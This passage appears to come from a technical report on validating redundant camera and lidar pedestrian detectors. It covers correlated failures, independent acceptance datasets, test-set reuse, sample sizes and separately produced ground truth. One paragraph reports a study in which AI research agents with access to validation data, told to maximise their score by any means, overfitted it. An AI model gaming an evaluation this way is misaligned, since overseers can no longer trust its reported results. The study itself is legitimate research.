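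Using different sensors may reduce the dependence without removing it. Schoneberg and colleagues measured this dependence between diagnostic tests on a scale where 0 means two tests make the same errors no more often than chance, and 1 means they make exactly the same errors. In published data, two tests for toxoplasmosis in pigs scored 0.33 for positive results and 0.49 for negative ones. A stool examination and a blood test for a parasitic worm, which work differently, still scored about 0.18 and 0.17.

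### People whom no detector reports

The example with three detectors used a fixed list of places, so the analyst could count the 90,000 places where no detector reported anything. Real recordings have no such list, so the analyst knows how many objects at least one detector reported, but not how many they all missed.

If there are no false alarms and the detectors are independent, the analyst can use their overlap to estimate how many people both miss. The camera and lidar detectors find 9,713 people in common, and each finds another 98 whom the other misses. The estimate is therefore 98 × 98 / 9,713, or about one person. It does not include the 90 people whom both detectors ignore because of the labelling rule.

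More detectors can help if some people are merely harder to detect than others. *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation* (2020) studies how to estimate the number of people missing from all of several overlapping lists. If the population falls into J groups with different chances of being on each list, a unique estimate requires at least 2J lists. An easy group and a hard group would therefore require at least four detectors, and three groups would require at least six. Four detectors would provide as many frequencies as there are unknowns for three groups, but this does not guarantee a unique answer.

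The proof also assumes that each group has some chance of appearing on every list. A group that all the detectors always miss violates this assumption, and adding more detectors that also miss it would not reveal how large the group is.

### Trials with car sensors

The car industry's interest in these methods comes from the cost of reference data. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, proposed estimating sensor reliability from fleets of ordinary cars, which encounter far more situations than a test team can label. Their method considers whether an area covered by several sensors contains an object at each moment, and whether each sensor reports one. It then estimates the sensors' error rates, including terms for errors they share.

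Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, using synthetic data for which they knew the correct answer. The software recovered the sensors' true reliability if its model of the errors and their dependence was adequate. They say the main difficulty is checking that model without a reference truth. The 2018 paper calls for more research into how radar, camera and lidar errors depend on each other, so choosing an adequate model for a real car was not yet routine.

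*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) tried the method on real data from an area that five sensors covered. It compared the estimates with a ground truth based on high-resolution lidar and human labelling. The estimates did not match exactly but were of the same order of magnitude.

This is encouraging for a rough comparison of sensors, but miss rates of 2% and 6% are also of the same order of magnitude. The ground truth may have omissions of its own. If a person reflects too few laser points, both the sensors and the ground truth could miss that person, and the estimate would agree with the ground truth even though both were wrong.

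Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied a similar method to driving data from Waymo. They could obtain close estimates, but the results were not robust to changes in the parameters. This is a serious problem for the intended use, because a manufacturer without a reference can't check which settings give a close estimate, and so can't tell which of several conflicting estimates to believe.

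### What agreement leaves open

If two detectors give different yes-or-no answers about the same place, exactly one of them is wrong, whether or not their errors are independent. The camera and lidar detectors disagreed 196 times, so they made at least 196 errors between them, and the worse detector made at least 98. Each actually made 189. The comparison gives no useful maximum for the number of errors, because any number of the matching answers could be shared errors.

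Perfect agreement between channels is compatible with very different failure rates. Suppose two detectors both report a pedestrian at the same 100 places and both report nothing at another 900. They may have found all 100 pedestrians, or there may be 200 pedestrians, half of whom both detectors missed. A third detector that always gave the same answers would help distinguish these cases only if there were some independent reason to believe it would have detected the other 100 pedestrians had they been there.

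To find shared misses, a project has to check some of the places where neither detector reported anything. In the example of 100,000 places, the camera and lidar detectors both reported nothing at 90,091, and 91 of these contain a person. A reviewer who checked a random sample of about 3,000 of these places would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the people, provided the reviewer did not apply the ten-point rule.

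## What makes an acceptance dataset independent?

Testing on recorded data covers only the situations that someone recorded. If the detector teams chose the recordings or tuned their detectors on them, a good result is weak evidence of how the detectors will perform on the road. Projects therefore try to accept their channels on an "independent" dataset, but "independent" can refer to at least six properties, and a dataset may have only some of them.

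| Property | Shared defect it removes | Defects that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Different items | Answers memorised from training | Whatever the two sets share because they come from one collection |
| Different places, times and equipment | Reliance on particular streets, weather or sensor units | Situations that both collections leave out |
| A separately written sampling plan | Gaps and imbalances carried over from the training data | Situations that neither planner thought of |
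| Different people | One team's assumptions and its interest in passing | Assumptions common among engineers in the field |
| Restricted access | Direct tuning to the test cases | Information that leaks out through reported scores |
| Limited reuse | Gradual tuning to reported scores | Any flaw the dataset had from the start |

None of the six corrects the labels. New people could record new streets following a new plan and still have the boxes drawn under the ten-point rule.

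### A random split separates only the items

The easiest way to get test data is to shuffle one collection and set part of it aside. This meets a common minimum requirement. For example, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data that has sufficient coverage and is disjoint from the learning data. But both parts come from the same streets, vehicles, collection plan and people.

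Items in an acceptance dataset may be nearly identical to items in the training data. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, a random split left 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. Keeping each group of near-duplicates on one side of the split reduced this to zero. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) also found such overlaps between the splits of existing datasets, and showed that models memorise both exact copies and near-identical images.

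For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), Babu, Pandey and colleagues interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another had found recordings of the same location made while driving in different directions. Those who had encountered leakage in industry said it was discovered in feasibility studies or pilots, but they could not have reported cases that nobody noticed.

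Keeping each driving sequence within one split prevents neighbouring frames from appearing in both training and test data, but the two can still share locations. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that about 80% of nuScenes validation samples and 85% of its test samples lie within five metres of a training sample. For Argoverse 2 the figures are 45% and 42%. With the data split by location instead, some methods for predicting the road layout lost more than 45 points of average precision. Pedestrian detectors would probably lose less because people, unlike roads, move around, but a detector could still learn that a particular bus stop usually has people at it.

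### New places and a new plan

A change of equipment can alter the test so much that it no longer measures the right thing. *GBlobs* (2025) reports that a lidar detector trained on nuScenes scored 18.4 on nuScenes and 0.9 on Waymo. The same type of detector trained on Waymo scored 40.2 on Waymo and 7.2 on nuScenes. Waymo's lidar returns about six times as many points per scan, and the places and labels also differ, so these scores don't show which difference caused the drops. But when detectors trained on Waymo were tested on KITTI, describing the points by local shape instead of absolute position raised the score from 46.8 to 67.8, so much of the loss in that test came from how the detector represented position, not from unfamiliar streets.

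Camera detectors seem less sensitive. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), mixing training datasets improved 2D pedestrian detection by up to 4% but worsened 3D detection by nearly 20% in some settings. It therefore makes sense to record acceptance data with the sensor model that the car will carry, but with different units on a different vehicle. This removes the quirks of one recording car and avoids testing on sensors that customers will never use.

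The sampling plan sets how many night scenes, children or parked vans the dataset should contain. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, point out that a test set split from the training data cannot reveal misbehaviour caused by imbalance in that data. They propose that testers list what can occur in operation, such as people's ages and heights, estimate how often each combination occurs, and draw test cases in those proportions.

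They tried this with a network that classifies photographs of pedestrians, whose accuracy the developer had measured at about 95.5%. Drawing test cases evenly across all combinations gave a clearly different accuracy. Drawing them in proportions estimated from public statistics and experience gave one close to the developer's. However, every test set came from the training data, so the experiment shows that the estimated proportions worked but doesn't show that the method finds situations the developers forgot.

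The plan should also not rely on existing labels. If planners count pedestrians by counting labelled boxes, the plan will also omit the people whom the labelling convention leaves out. Planners can avoid this by choosing streets and times of day instead.

### People and access

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that the verification standard IEEE 1012 distinguishes an organisation's technical, managerial and financial independence. A test department may have its own engineers and methods, for example, but depend on the project manager for its budget. Even full organisational independence doesn't make failures statistically independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the failures of different programs were correlated even though the programmers never communicated.

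Access to the test matters because people and software can exploit whatever it reveals. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studied AI agents that carry out machine-learning research. When the agents had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximise their score by any means, their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. In a separate experiment, agents could only submit models and learn whether each one beat the previous best. They did at least as well as agents that saw full scores, so withholding detail need not slow development much.

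### How repeated use turns acceptance data into development data

A test set can lose its independence even when its cases stay hidden, if developers keep receiving scores on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and gave every example one of two equally likely labels at random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They used half of the examples for training and held out the rest. A simulated analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 that looked best in training. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, because the analyst had already used those data to choose the attributes.

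The risk grows with the number of models that depend on earlier results. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), if someone chooses k models in advance, the worst-case error grows only with the square root of log k. If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the guarantee becomes exponentially worse in k, and it is worthless once there are as many models as test items. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, an AI competition whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024.

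Reusing test sets has distorted real benchmark results less than the theory might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Repeated tuning should have made later models lose more accuracy than early ones, but they lost less, and the ranking hardly changed. The more likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder, since a test set of only the easiest candidates almost restored the original ImageNet scores.

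This is more reassuring for people who compare models than for a safety engineer, who needs the failure rate itself. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate rose from 1.6% on the original dataset to 4.5% on a new one built by the same written procedure. The new labellers also followed the original instructions, so an error in the labelling convention would have affected both datasets.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that reuse did so little harm because the models were similar, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) suggests that the large number of classes helped. Neither explanation is very reassuring for redundant channels, because a detector that decides between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" has only two classes, and channels that make similar errors defeat the purpose of redundancy.

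Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to compare choosing settings on validation data with choosing them on the test set. Tuning on the test set raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task, with almost no change in rankings. But they tried settings at random, and a developer who learns from each result could overfit more. Even a gain of 0.1 percentage points is ten times a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The absolute effect would probably be smaller for a channel that fails so rarely, but when a test is expected to contain only a few failures, avoiding them by luck changes the estimate a great deal.

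Reusing a test set is riskier when developers get detailed feedback. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied leaderboards that score several criteria at once. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k to support k submissions in the worst case. If the number of criteria also grows like log k, the test set must grow with √k. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. With per-task feedback, the attacker's model came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the feedback was only an overall score. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. An acceptance report broken down by darkness, rain and distance is valuable to safety reviewers, but if the development teams see it too, the dataset can be reused fewer times.

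### Separate sets for development, one set for acceptance

Popov and Littlewood's result favours giving each team its own test cases. But two separate tests can't show how often the channels fail together, because no demand appears in both.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes recordings. For labelled pedestrians, the results were:

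| | Lidar detector finds | Lidar detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector finds | 28.4% | 13.7% | 42.1% |
| Camera detector misses | 20.8% | 37.1% | 57.9% |
| Total | 49.2% | 50.8% | 100% |

Separate tests would have given only each detector's own miss rate, 57.9% and 50.8%. With those rates, the share of objects missed by both could be anything from 8.7% to 50.8%. It would be 29.4% if the misses were independent, but the measured share is 37.1%. Within ten metres, both detectors missed 5.2% of objects of all classes, compared with 2.9% expected under independence.

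These are not safety failure rates, because they include distant people and single frames, count a detection only if its box overlapped the reference box well enough, and leave out people who have no reference box. But the table shows what only a paired test, not separate tests, can measure.

A project can get most of both benefits by separating the stages:

1. Each team receives its own development test set, from different drives and preferably a different sampling plan. It doesn't see the other team's cases or results.
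2. Testers outside both teams plan and record the acceptance drives. All the sensors run at once, because the channels must face the same moment.
3. Annotators label these recordings under a convention that neither channel learned from. It starts from what the car must brake for, not from how many lidar points a person returns.
4. The project freezes both channels, including their thresholds, and writes down the pass criteria, with a separate limit for joint failures.
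5. The testers run every channel on every recording and store the result for each demand, so that they can count individual and joint failures.

This design keeps one source of dependence, because an acceptance dataset that misses a fault can let it through in both channels, as in the crutches example. This dependence is unavoidable when measuring joint failures, but it doesn't invalidate the confidence calculation for a particular pair of channels that the project froze before the test. The recordings also cover only the sensors on the test vehicle. If the project later adds a thermal camera, it needs new drives to measure how often that channel fails together with the others.

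### How many demands the test needs

Suppose a project wants to show that the probability of failure on demand is below p. If the true probability were p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent demands would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The test must be larger if the pass criteria allow failures:

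| Failure probability to rule out | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

These are minimum sizes, and a pair that meets the limit can still fail the test. A pair whose true failure probability is half the limit passes the no-failure test only 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time.

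Estimating a rate precisely takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a claimed 5% failure rate to within a tenth of its value takes 9,326 tests, even if the tester accepts a one-in-five risk of each kind of wrong verdict. By the same scaling, a rate of 10⁻⁴ would take nearly 5 million tests.

Directly measuring a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁶ for a redundant pair takes 3 million demands. Testing each channel on 3,000 demands, claiming 10⁻³ for each and multiplying gives the same figure with a thousandth of the data, but this assumes the independence that the test was supposed to check.

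The demands must also be independent of each other. nuScenes has about 40 labelled frames per driving sequence, so a person waiting at a crossing may have 40 boxes. If 30,000 boxes show only 750 people, and a detector either finds a person in every frame or in none, the test has only 750 independent demands. If the detector passes them all, the test rules out a failure probability above 0.4%, whereas 30,000 independent demands would rule out one above 0.01%.

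### The case for sharing data

Numbers like these are the best argument for sharing data. A project that can afford 60,000 labelled pedestrians may not want to divide them into three sets. Popov and Littlewood's cost argument also supports pooling when test cases are expensive to create. Sharing also makes comparisons fairer. If two channels run on different recordings, one may score worse only because its recordings are harder, as the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set showed. The combined design keeps this advantage for the final comparison but not during development.

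Recordings of rare events are the hardest to divide. If a project has only twelve recordings of people on crutches at night, three equal sets would get four each. Four successes rule out only a miss rate above about 53%, so these recordings would probably be more useful in development, where even one can expose a fault. For acceptance, the project could stage or simulate more scenes.

Even a large random sample can contain too few rare cases. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a test with 30,000 pedestrians includes about 30 wheelchair users. Even if a channel detects all 30, its miss rate for that group could still be as high as roughly 10%. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend sampling each kind of situation separately and weighting the results by how often it occurs. The project could then test 3,000 wheelchair users without overstating their share of traffic.

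### What to do after a failed acceptance test

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for developers to return to earlier stages if a channel fails, either to gather more data or to revise the requirements. Whether the acceptance dataset remains independent depends on how much the developers learn from the failure.

Engineers usually need to see the recordings on which a detector failed to find the cause, and they then need fresh data for the next attempt. One engineer interviewed by Babu and colleagues recommended a fixed evaluation set from completely different locations. That prevents leakage through careless splitting, but it doesn't help once a team has used the set to repair its detector. Constantly re-splitting the data doesn't help either, because it leaves no valid test set, as another engineer said.

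Fresh data alone does not make unlimited attempts safe. A pair with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁴ has a 5% chance of passing a test with 30,000 demands. If the project keeps submitting versions that are no better, after fourteen attempts the chance that at least one has passed is more than half. To keep the overall chance to at most 5%, the project can fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% between them. With two attempts, each needs ln(40)/p, or about 37,000 demands.

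Testers can reuse a dataset if they tell the developers only that a version failed. The developers then learn nothing that could adapt the next version to particular recordings, so k attempts are equivalent to k versions chosen in advance. The chance that any unacceptable version passes is at most k(1 − p)ⁿ, which stays below 5% if n is at least ln(20k)/p. For p = 10⁻⁴, ten attempts need about 53,000 demands in total, instead of 53,000 for each attempt. Dwork and colleagues use the same kind of argument, counting the possible sequences of feedback, for one of their methods of reusing held-out data. This argument no longer holds once a developer sees a recording on which a version failed, and it does not correct for gaps in the sampling plan.

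A practical compromise is to record a reserve dataset at the start, seal it in several parts and open one part after each failure. If both channels missed the same people, the project has to decide whether to give those recordings to one team or both. Giving them to both teams may repair more faults, but it also recreates a shared development test set. Giving them to one team keeps the channels' repairs separate, and repairing one channel may be enough because either channel alone can make the car brake.

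The teams will probably also dispute some of the labels on the cases their channels failed. Some objections will be right, but reviewing only the failed cases would bring back the bias of discrepant analysis. The testers should therefore set the review rules before the first test, and the review should include a random sample of undisputed cases.

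## How can ground truth be produced separately?

An acceptance dataset can be independent in every other respect and still use the old labelling convention. If the project in the running example records new streets but gives a second supplier the existing labelling guideline, the new labels will omit people between vans about as often as the old ones did, and the measured joint miss rate will still be about 90 times too low.

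Even a new guideline can repeat earlier omissions. When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four public datasets, they kept each dataset's list of object classes, so the new labels could not include any kind of object missing from that list. Similarly, two guidelines written by different people may both leave out a child in a stroller if they start from the same class list.

A separate guideline should therefore start from the safety requirement, for example "record every person the car might have to brake for, regardless of what the sensors returned". Several methods can establish where those people were, and each makes the ground truth depend on the channels in a different way.

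### Measuring positions directly

One way is to have the pedestrian carry a satellite receiver. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by metres. *Real-time kinematic* (RTK) positioning uses a nearby base station at a known location, which has nearly the same errors as the moving receiver and sends a correction signal that can remove most of them. The car carries a second receiver, and the difference between the two positions shows where a detector should report the person. *Automatic generation of ground truth for the evaluation of obstacle detection* (2018) describes this method for pairs of vehicles. *Evaluating Roadside Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) extends it to a pedestrian with a portable unit and reports an accuracy of a few centimetres for the units on its vehicles. This reference would include the woman between the vans no matter how few laser points landed on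 her.

Scheiner, Haag and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Ground Truth Estimation For Automotive Radar Tracking Applications*, put the satellite receiver in a backpack and the antenna on a hat. They used the positions to decide which radar reflections came from the wearer, then compared the result with a human expert's labels. Precision and recall were both above 99%. In one cycling recording, the satellite signal was disturbed and recall fell to 86%. Adding an inertial sensor, which measures the wearer's movement, raised recall to 98%. The backpack also made pedestrians appear slightly larger in the radar data, though an ordinary backpack would probably do the same.

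The main limitation is that the reference contains only people who carry the equipment. On a site open to the public, a correct detection of a passer-by therefore looks like a false alarm. Each demand also needs an equipped person, so a test with tens of thousands of different pedestrians is not feasible.

A positioning reference can also share parts with the system under test. *Deep urban unaided precise Global Navigation Satellite System vehicle positioning* (2019) rejected an earlier ground truth because it was partly based on the same position estimates it was supposed to check. The replacement, with a self-reported accuracy of 2 to 20 cm, used a separate receiver and inertial sensor. But it shared an antenna with the system under test, so an antenna fault could still have affected both.

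### Better sensors and other viewpoints

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) distinguishes *ground truth*, a perfect description of the world, from a *reference*, an approximation of it produced by a better system than the one under test. The most common reference is a set of human labels on the tested sensors' own recordings. This needs no extra hardware, but annotators can hardly label people who were hidden from those sensors.

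A project can add a better sensor to the test car. A lidar with more beams might return forty points from a woman between two vans, where the production lidar returns four. But the same van blocks both lidars if they are on the same roof, and a dark coat that reflects little laser light weakens both signals. A reference lidar is therefore a more independent check on the camera channel than on the lidar channel. Automated cars often already carry the best available sensors, so there is nothing better to use as a reference. Berk and colleagues add that road tests need very capable reference sensors and some manual labelling, which is expensive at the required scale.

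Moving the sensor away from the car removes more of the dependence than using a better sensor on the car. From a drone or a tall building, parked vans hide far fewer people, although treetops and bridges hide others. People can also check a list of objects more easily against overhead video than against incomplete data from the car. *Highly accurate digital traffic recording as a basis for future mobility research* (2021) describes a hovering drone as accurate and cheap to operate. Darkness and fog still affect both an ordinary camera on a drone and the car's camera.

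External sensors have their own errors. Their clocks and coordinates must match the car's, and at 50 km/h a timing error of a tenth of a second shifts the car's apparent position by 1.4 metres. Automatic references also fail occasionally, which may not matter in a small trial but does when measuring a failure rate of one in ten thousand.

### Staged scenes and later outcomes

On a closed proving ground, the testers know who is present because they placed each person there. They also know which places are empty, so they can count false alarms. Surveyors can measure the positions of posts, kerbs and parked vehicles beforehand. The testers could place someone between two vans at several distances, in rain and after dark.

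Berk and colleagues describe a way to turn such tests into a failure rate. Engineers learn how detection depends on conditions such as rain and light, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. This takes less testing than road driving, but they must already know which conditions matter and be able to measure them. The method also handles combinations of conditions only to a limited extent. Each staged scene takes a lot of work, and artificial rain may not behave like real rain. The remaining dependence comes from the planners, because if they used the same list of hazards for the training recordings and the staged tests, both will omit any situation that isn't on the list.

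In medicine, ground truth often comes from what happens later. A biopsy or several years of follow-up can reveal whether a suspicious scan showed disease, and neither depends on how a radiologist read the scan. In driving, the wait may be only seconds. If the woman steps out from between the vans, the lidar soon returns hundreds of points from her, and an annotator can trace her back through the recording to the moment when the lidar returned four.

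This takes little extra work because the recording already exists, but it works only for people who become visible. Someone who turns back towards the pavement may never be given a bounding box. Biopsies have a similar gap, because doctors seldom take one from a patient who seems healthy.

### Annotating again from nothing

For ordinary traffic, people will usually have to look at the recordings again. It helps to ask them about simple facts. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* replaced the question "Is the object a pedestrian?" with separate questions about whether it was a real human and what the person was doing. A guideline for emergency braking may need only the first answer, since the car must also brake for someone sitting on the kerb.

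That project used two methods to find people. Drawing boxes directly produced 2,833 boxes, and marking people with dots before drawing boxes produced 2,099. Together they produced 3,078, so each method found people whom the other missed. Finding and boxing took about 104 seconds of work per box, and voting on its content took another 125 seconds. At that rate, 30,000 pedestrians would take about 1,900 hours. Penquitt and colleagues paid €4.50 an hour, so their 5,000 hours of annotation cost €22,500 in wages.

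The annotators should not see the old labels, any model's output or each other's answers. Baltay and colleagues blinded three readers of knee X-rays in this way, and added ten images chosen to include more borderline cases so that the readers would not expect every knee to be clearly healthy or diseased. Blinding made the readers independent of the old labels but did not make them accurate. Their agreement on the five-grade scale was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

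### What a suggestion does to an annotator

Projects are often tempted to save time by showing annotators a model's labels and asking for corrections. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with 2,784 people who checked suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Bonus payments made no consistent difference. Annotators are similarly tempted to accept a model's labels when a pedestrian is missing, because adding a box takes extra work.

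Beck and colleagues also warn that annotators may agree only because they saw the same suggestions, so their agreement can overstate the quality of the labels. They cite earlier work in which annotators made more systematic errors with model suggestions and more random errors without them. Systematic errors are far worse for verifying redundant channels, because random omissions barely change the measured joint miss rate.

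Annotators may correct a model's suggestions often and still be influenced by them. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people who labelled video segments accepted 24% of a model's suggestions unchanged and moved the boundaries of 65%, but they may still have worked from the model's segments instead of looking for their own. Showing reviewers where a model is uncertain can also leave errors in place. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), reviewers who saw such cues edited the model's confident boxes less often. This saves effort if the confidence is justified, but the cues can't flag a pedestrian the model missed, because there is no box to mark as uncertain.

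The relabelling of Cityscapes allows a rough comparison. Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators the original boxes on the training images and asked them to add missing objects, but had them label the validation images from scratch.

| Errors found, as a share of original boxes | Original boxes shown | Started from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Missing boxes | 7.6% | 12.2% |
| Misplaced boxes | 2.2% | 12.3% |
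| Wrong classes | 0.04% | 0.6% |

Much of the difference in the last two rows follows from the instructions, which treated the original boxes as correct. The images also came from different parts of the dataset. But annotators had to look for missing objects in both cases, and those who saw the original boxes found proportionally fewer.

The same team measured the effect of suggesting a class. Normally, each annotator saw a box with a proposed class, such as "cup". For 1,000 random objects from each dataset, and from each group of COCO classes, 11 annotators also chose a class without seeing a proposed one.

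| | Votes for the proposed class, no proposal shown | Proposal shown | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen objects | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 |
| COCO, accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | +14.2 |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | +7.0 |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 |
| COCO, people | 88.3% | 87.6% | −0.7 |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 |

The bias was large for kitchen objects, which are easy to confuse, but there was no sign of it for KITTI. Answering without a proposal took about twice as long. A statistical correction reduced the bias for kitchen objects from 16.8 points to 7.2, but the size of the correction had to be calculated from answers given without a proposal.

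The KITTI result is only partly reassuring. It suggests that people who look at a box in a street scene will not label a van as a car just because the screen shows that label. But every object in the experiment already had a box, so it did not test whether annotators overlook a person because the existing labels omit them, which is the error that matters most for the two detectors.

### Checking a sample

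A project that cannot afford to relabel everything can relabel a random sample of scenes and use the result to correct the measured failure rate. For each sampled scene, let e be the number of joint misses under the new labels minus the number under the old ones. If N is the total number of scenes and n the number in the sample, then

estimated joint misses = joint misses under the old labels + N × (average of e)

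standard error ≈ N × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of e across the sampled scenes. The formula adds people whom the old labels omitted and subtracts wrong boxes, such as boxes around reflections.

Suppose the 10,000 pedestrians in the running example appear in 5,000 scenes, and auditors relabel 1,000 of those scenes. A typical sample contains 2,000 pedestrians, of whom 20 have no box in the original labels. Both detectors missed 18 of these 20. The average of e is then 18 / 1,000 = 0.018, so the estimated number of joint misses is 1 + 5,000 × 0.018 = 91. The same calculation for the number of pedestrians gives 9,900 + 5,000 × 0.020 = 10,000. The corrected joint miss rate is therefore 91 / 10,000 = 0.91%, compared with 0.01% under the original labels.

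The correction adds uncertainty because it depends on only 18 people. If they were all in different scenes, a 95% interval would run from about 0.5% to 1.4%. If they stood in six groups of three, the standard error would be about 1.7 times as large. At nearly four minutes per box, the audit would take about 130 hours.

Even if the auditors found no omitted person whom both detectors missed, such people could still make up to 0.15% of pedestrians, 15 times the measured joint rate. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 audited pedestrians, as many as a failure-free acceptance test needs for the same limit. An audit is therefore good at exposing a serious problem, but a claim of a very low joint failure rate needs separate labels for roughly the whole dataset. The project can improve the audit's chance of finding such people by sampling streets with parked vehicles more heavily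 and reducing their weight in the calculation to compensate.

The auditors must sample scenes rather than existing labels, because an omitted person has no label to select. In the running example, all 9,900 boxes are correct, so someone could check every one and find no error. Penquitt and colleagues used both kinds of sample on KITTI. Among 200 randomly chosen labels, an expert found five with a class that was certainly wrong. In the random sample of whole images, about two in five visible objects had no box, ignored regions included.

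Auditing only the places that software flags as suspicious doesn't work, because the detection methods in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* missed up to 66% of the label errors. The audit can sample whole drives or stretches of road, so that neighbouring frames of the same person don't count as separate evidence.

Auditors overlook people too. If they found only three quarters of the omitted pedestrians in the example, the corrected rate would be about 0.69%. Two auditors who search separately can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many people both missed, though this estimate has the same weakness as the one from two detectors. Comparing the new labels with the old ones after the blind work is finished also helps. After Penquitt and colleagues added back the valid boxes that only the original labels contained, the share of visible objects without a box fell from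 6.1% to 3.6% on COCO and from 11.6% to 10.6% on KITTI.

### When there is no single right answer

Some disagreements will remain however carefully people look. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) traces them to two causes. The image may be too dark, blurred or obstructed to show whether a shape is a person, or the class definition may depend on a detail the image doesn't show. For example, many guidelines call a cyclist waiting at a traffic light a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground.

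Disagreements about definitions often don't matter for safety. If the car must brake for both pedestrians and cyclists, the guideline can combine them into one class so that annotators don't need to tell them apart. Where the distinction does matter, it is better to give annotators a simple rule and require one label than to record how each of them interpreted the rule.

Whether a person was there at all is different, because that question has a true answer even if the image doesn't show it. If six annotators say there was a person between the vans and five say there wasn't, the project should first look for better evidence, such as later frames or another viewpoint. One label is enough if that evidence settles the question. Otherwise, the votes are more informative than a forced label, which would hide the doubt.

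Schwirten and colleagues use a measure of ambiguity that runs from 0 to 1:

ambiguity = 1 − (share of definite answers) × 2 × |share of "yes" among definite answers − ½|

If 11 annotators give six "yes", three "no" and two "can't tell" answers, the ambiguity is 1 − 9/11 × 2 × |6/9 − 1/2|, or about 0.73. If all 11 say "yes", it is 0. To save money, the team used a model to predict the votes. That may be acceptable for training data, but in an acceptance dataset it would put model output back into the ground truth.

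Schwirten and colleagues trained one pedestrian detector on all the data and another without cases that scored 0.65 or more for ambiguity. The second did better overall but worse on heavily hidden people, because the team had removed a disproportionate share of them. Removing ambiguous cases from the test data improved every score for both detectors. The team recommends such pruning, with checks that the data remain representative. Pruning the data for an acceptance test would be a mistake, because it raises the score without improving the detector, and the people it removes are often those a second channel is meant to detect.

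It is safer to calculate the result both with and without the disputed cases. Suppose the annotators agree that 12 of the 18 possible people in the audit are people but disagree about the other six. The corrected joint miss rate is 0.61% if none of the six was a person and 0.91% if all were. If the pass limit lies between those values, the project has to gather more evidence or assume the worse case.

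Baltay and colleagues similarly compared three ways of handling the 23 knees that their panel could not classify: leaving them out, counting them all as healthy, and counting them all as diseased. The classifier's help did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three analyses. But when students wrongly followed the classifier, the kind of mistake depended on how the unclear knees were counted. Of the 354 such mistakes when those knees were counted as healthy, 247 were false alarms, whereas all 533 were missed disease when the knees were counted as diseased.

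## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Safety standards use the word "independent" for several different relationships. Test data can be independent of training data, and the people who verify a detector can be independent of the people who built it. The test evidence for one redundant channel can also be independent of the evidence for the other. For the two pedestrian detectors in the running example, these would mean:

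| Kept separate | In the running example | Would it expose the missing box for the woman between the vans? |
|---|---|---|
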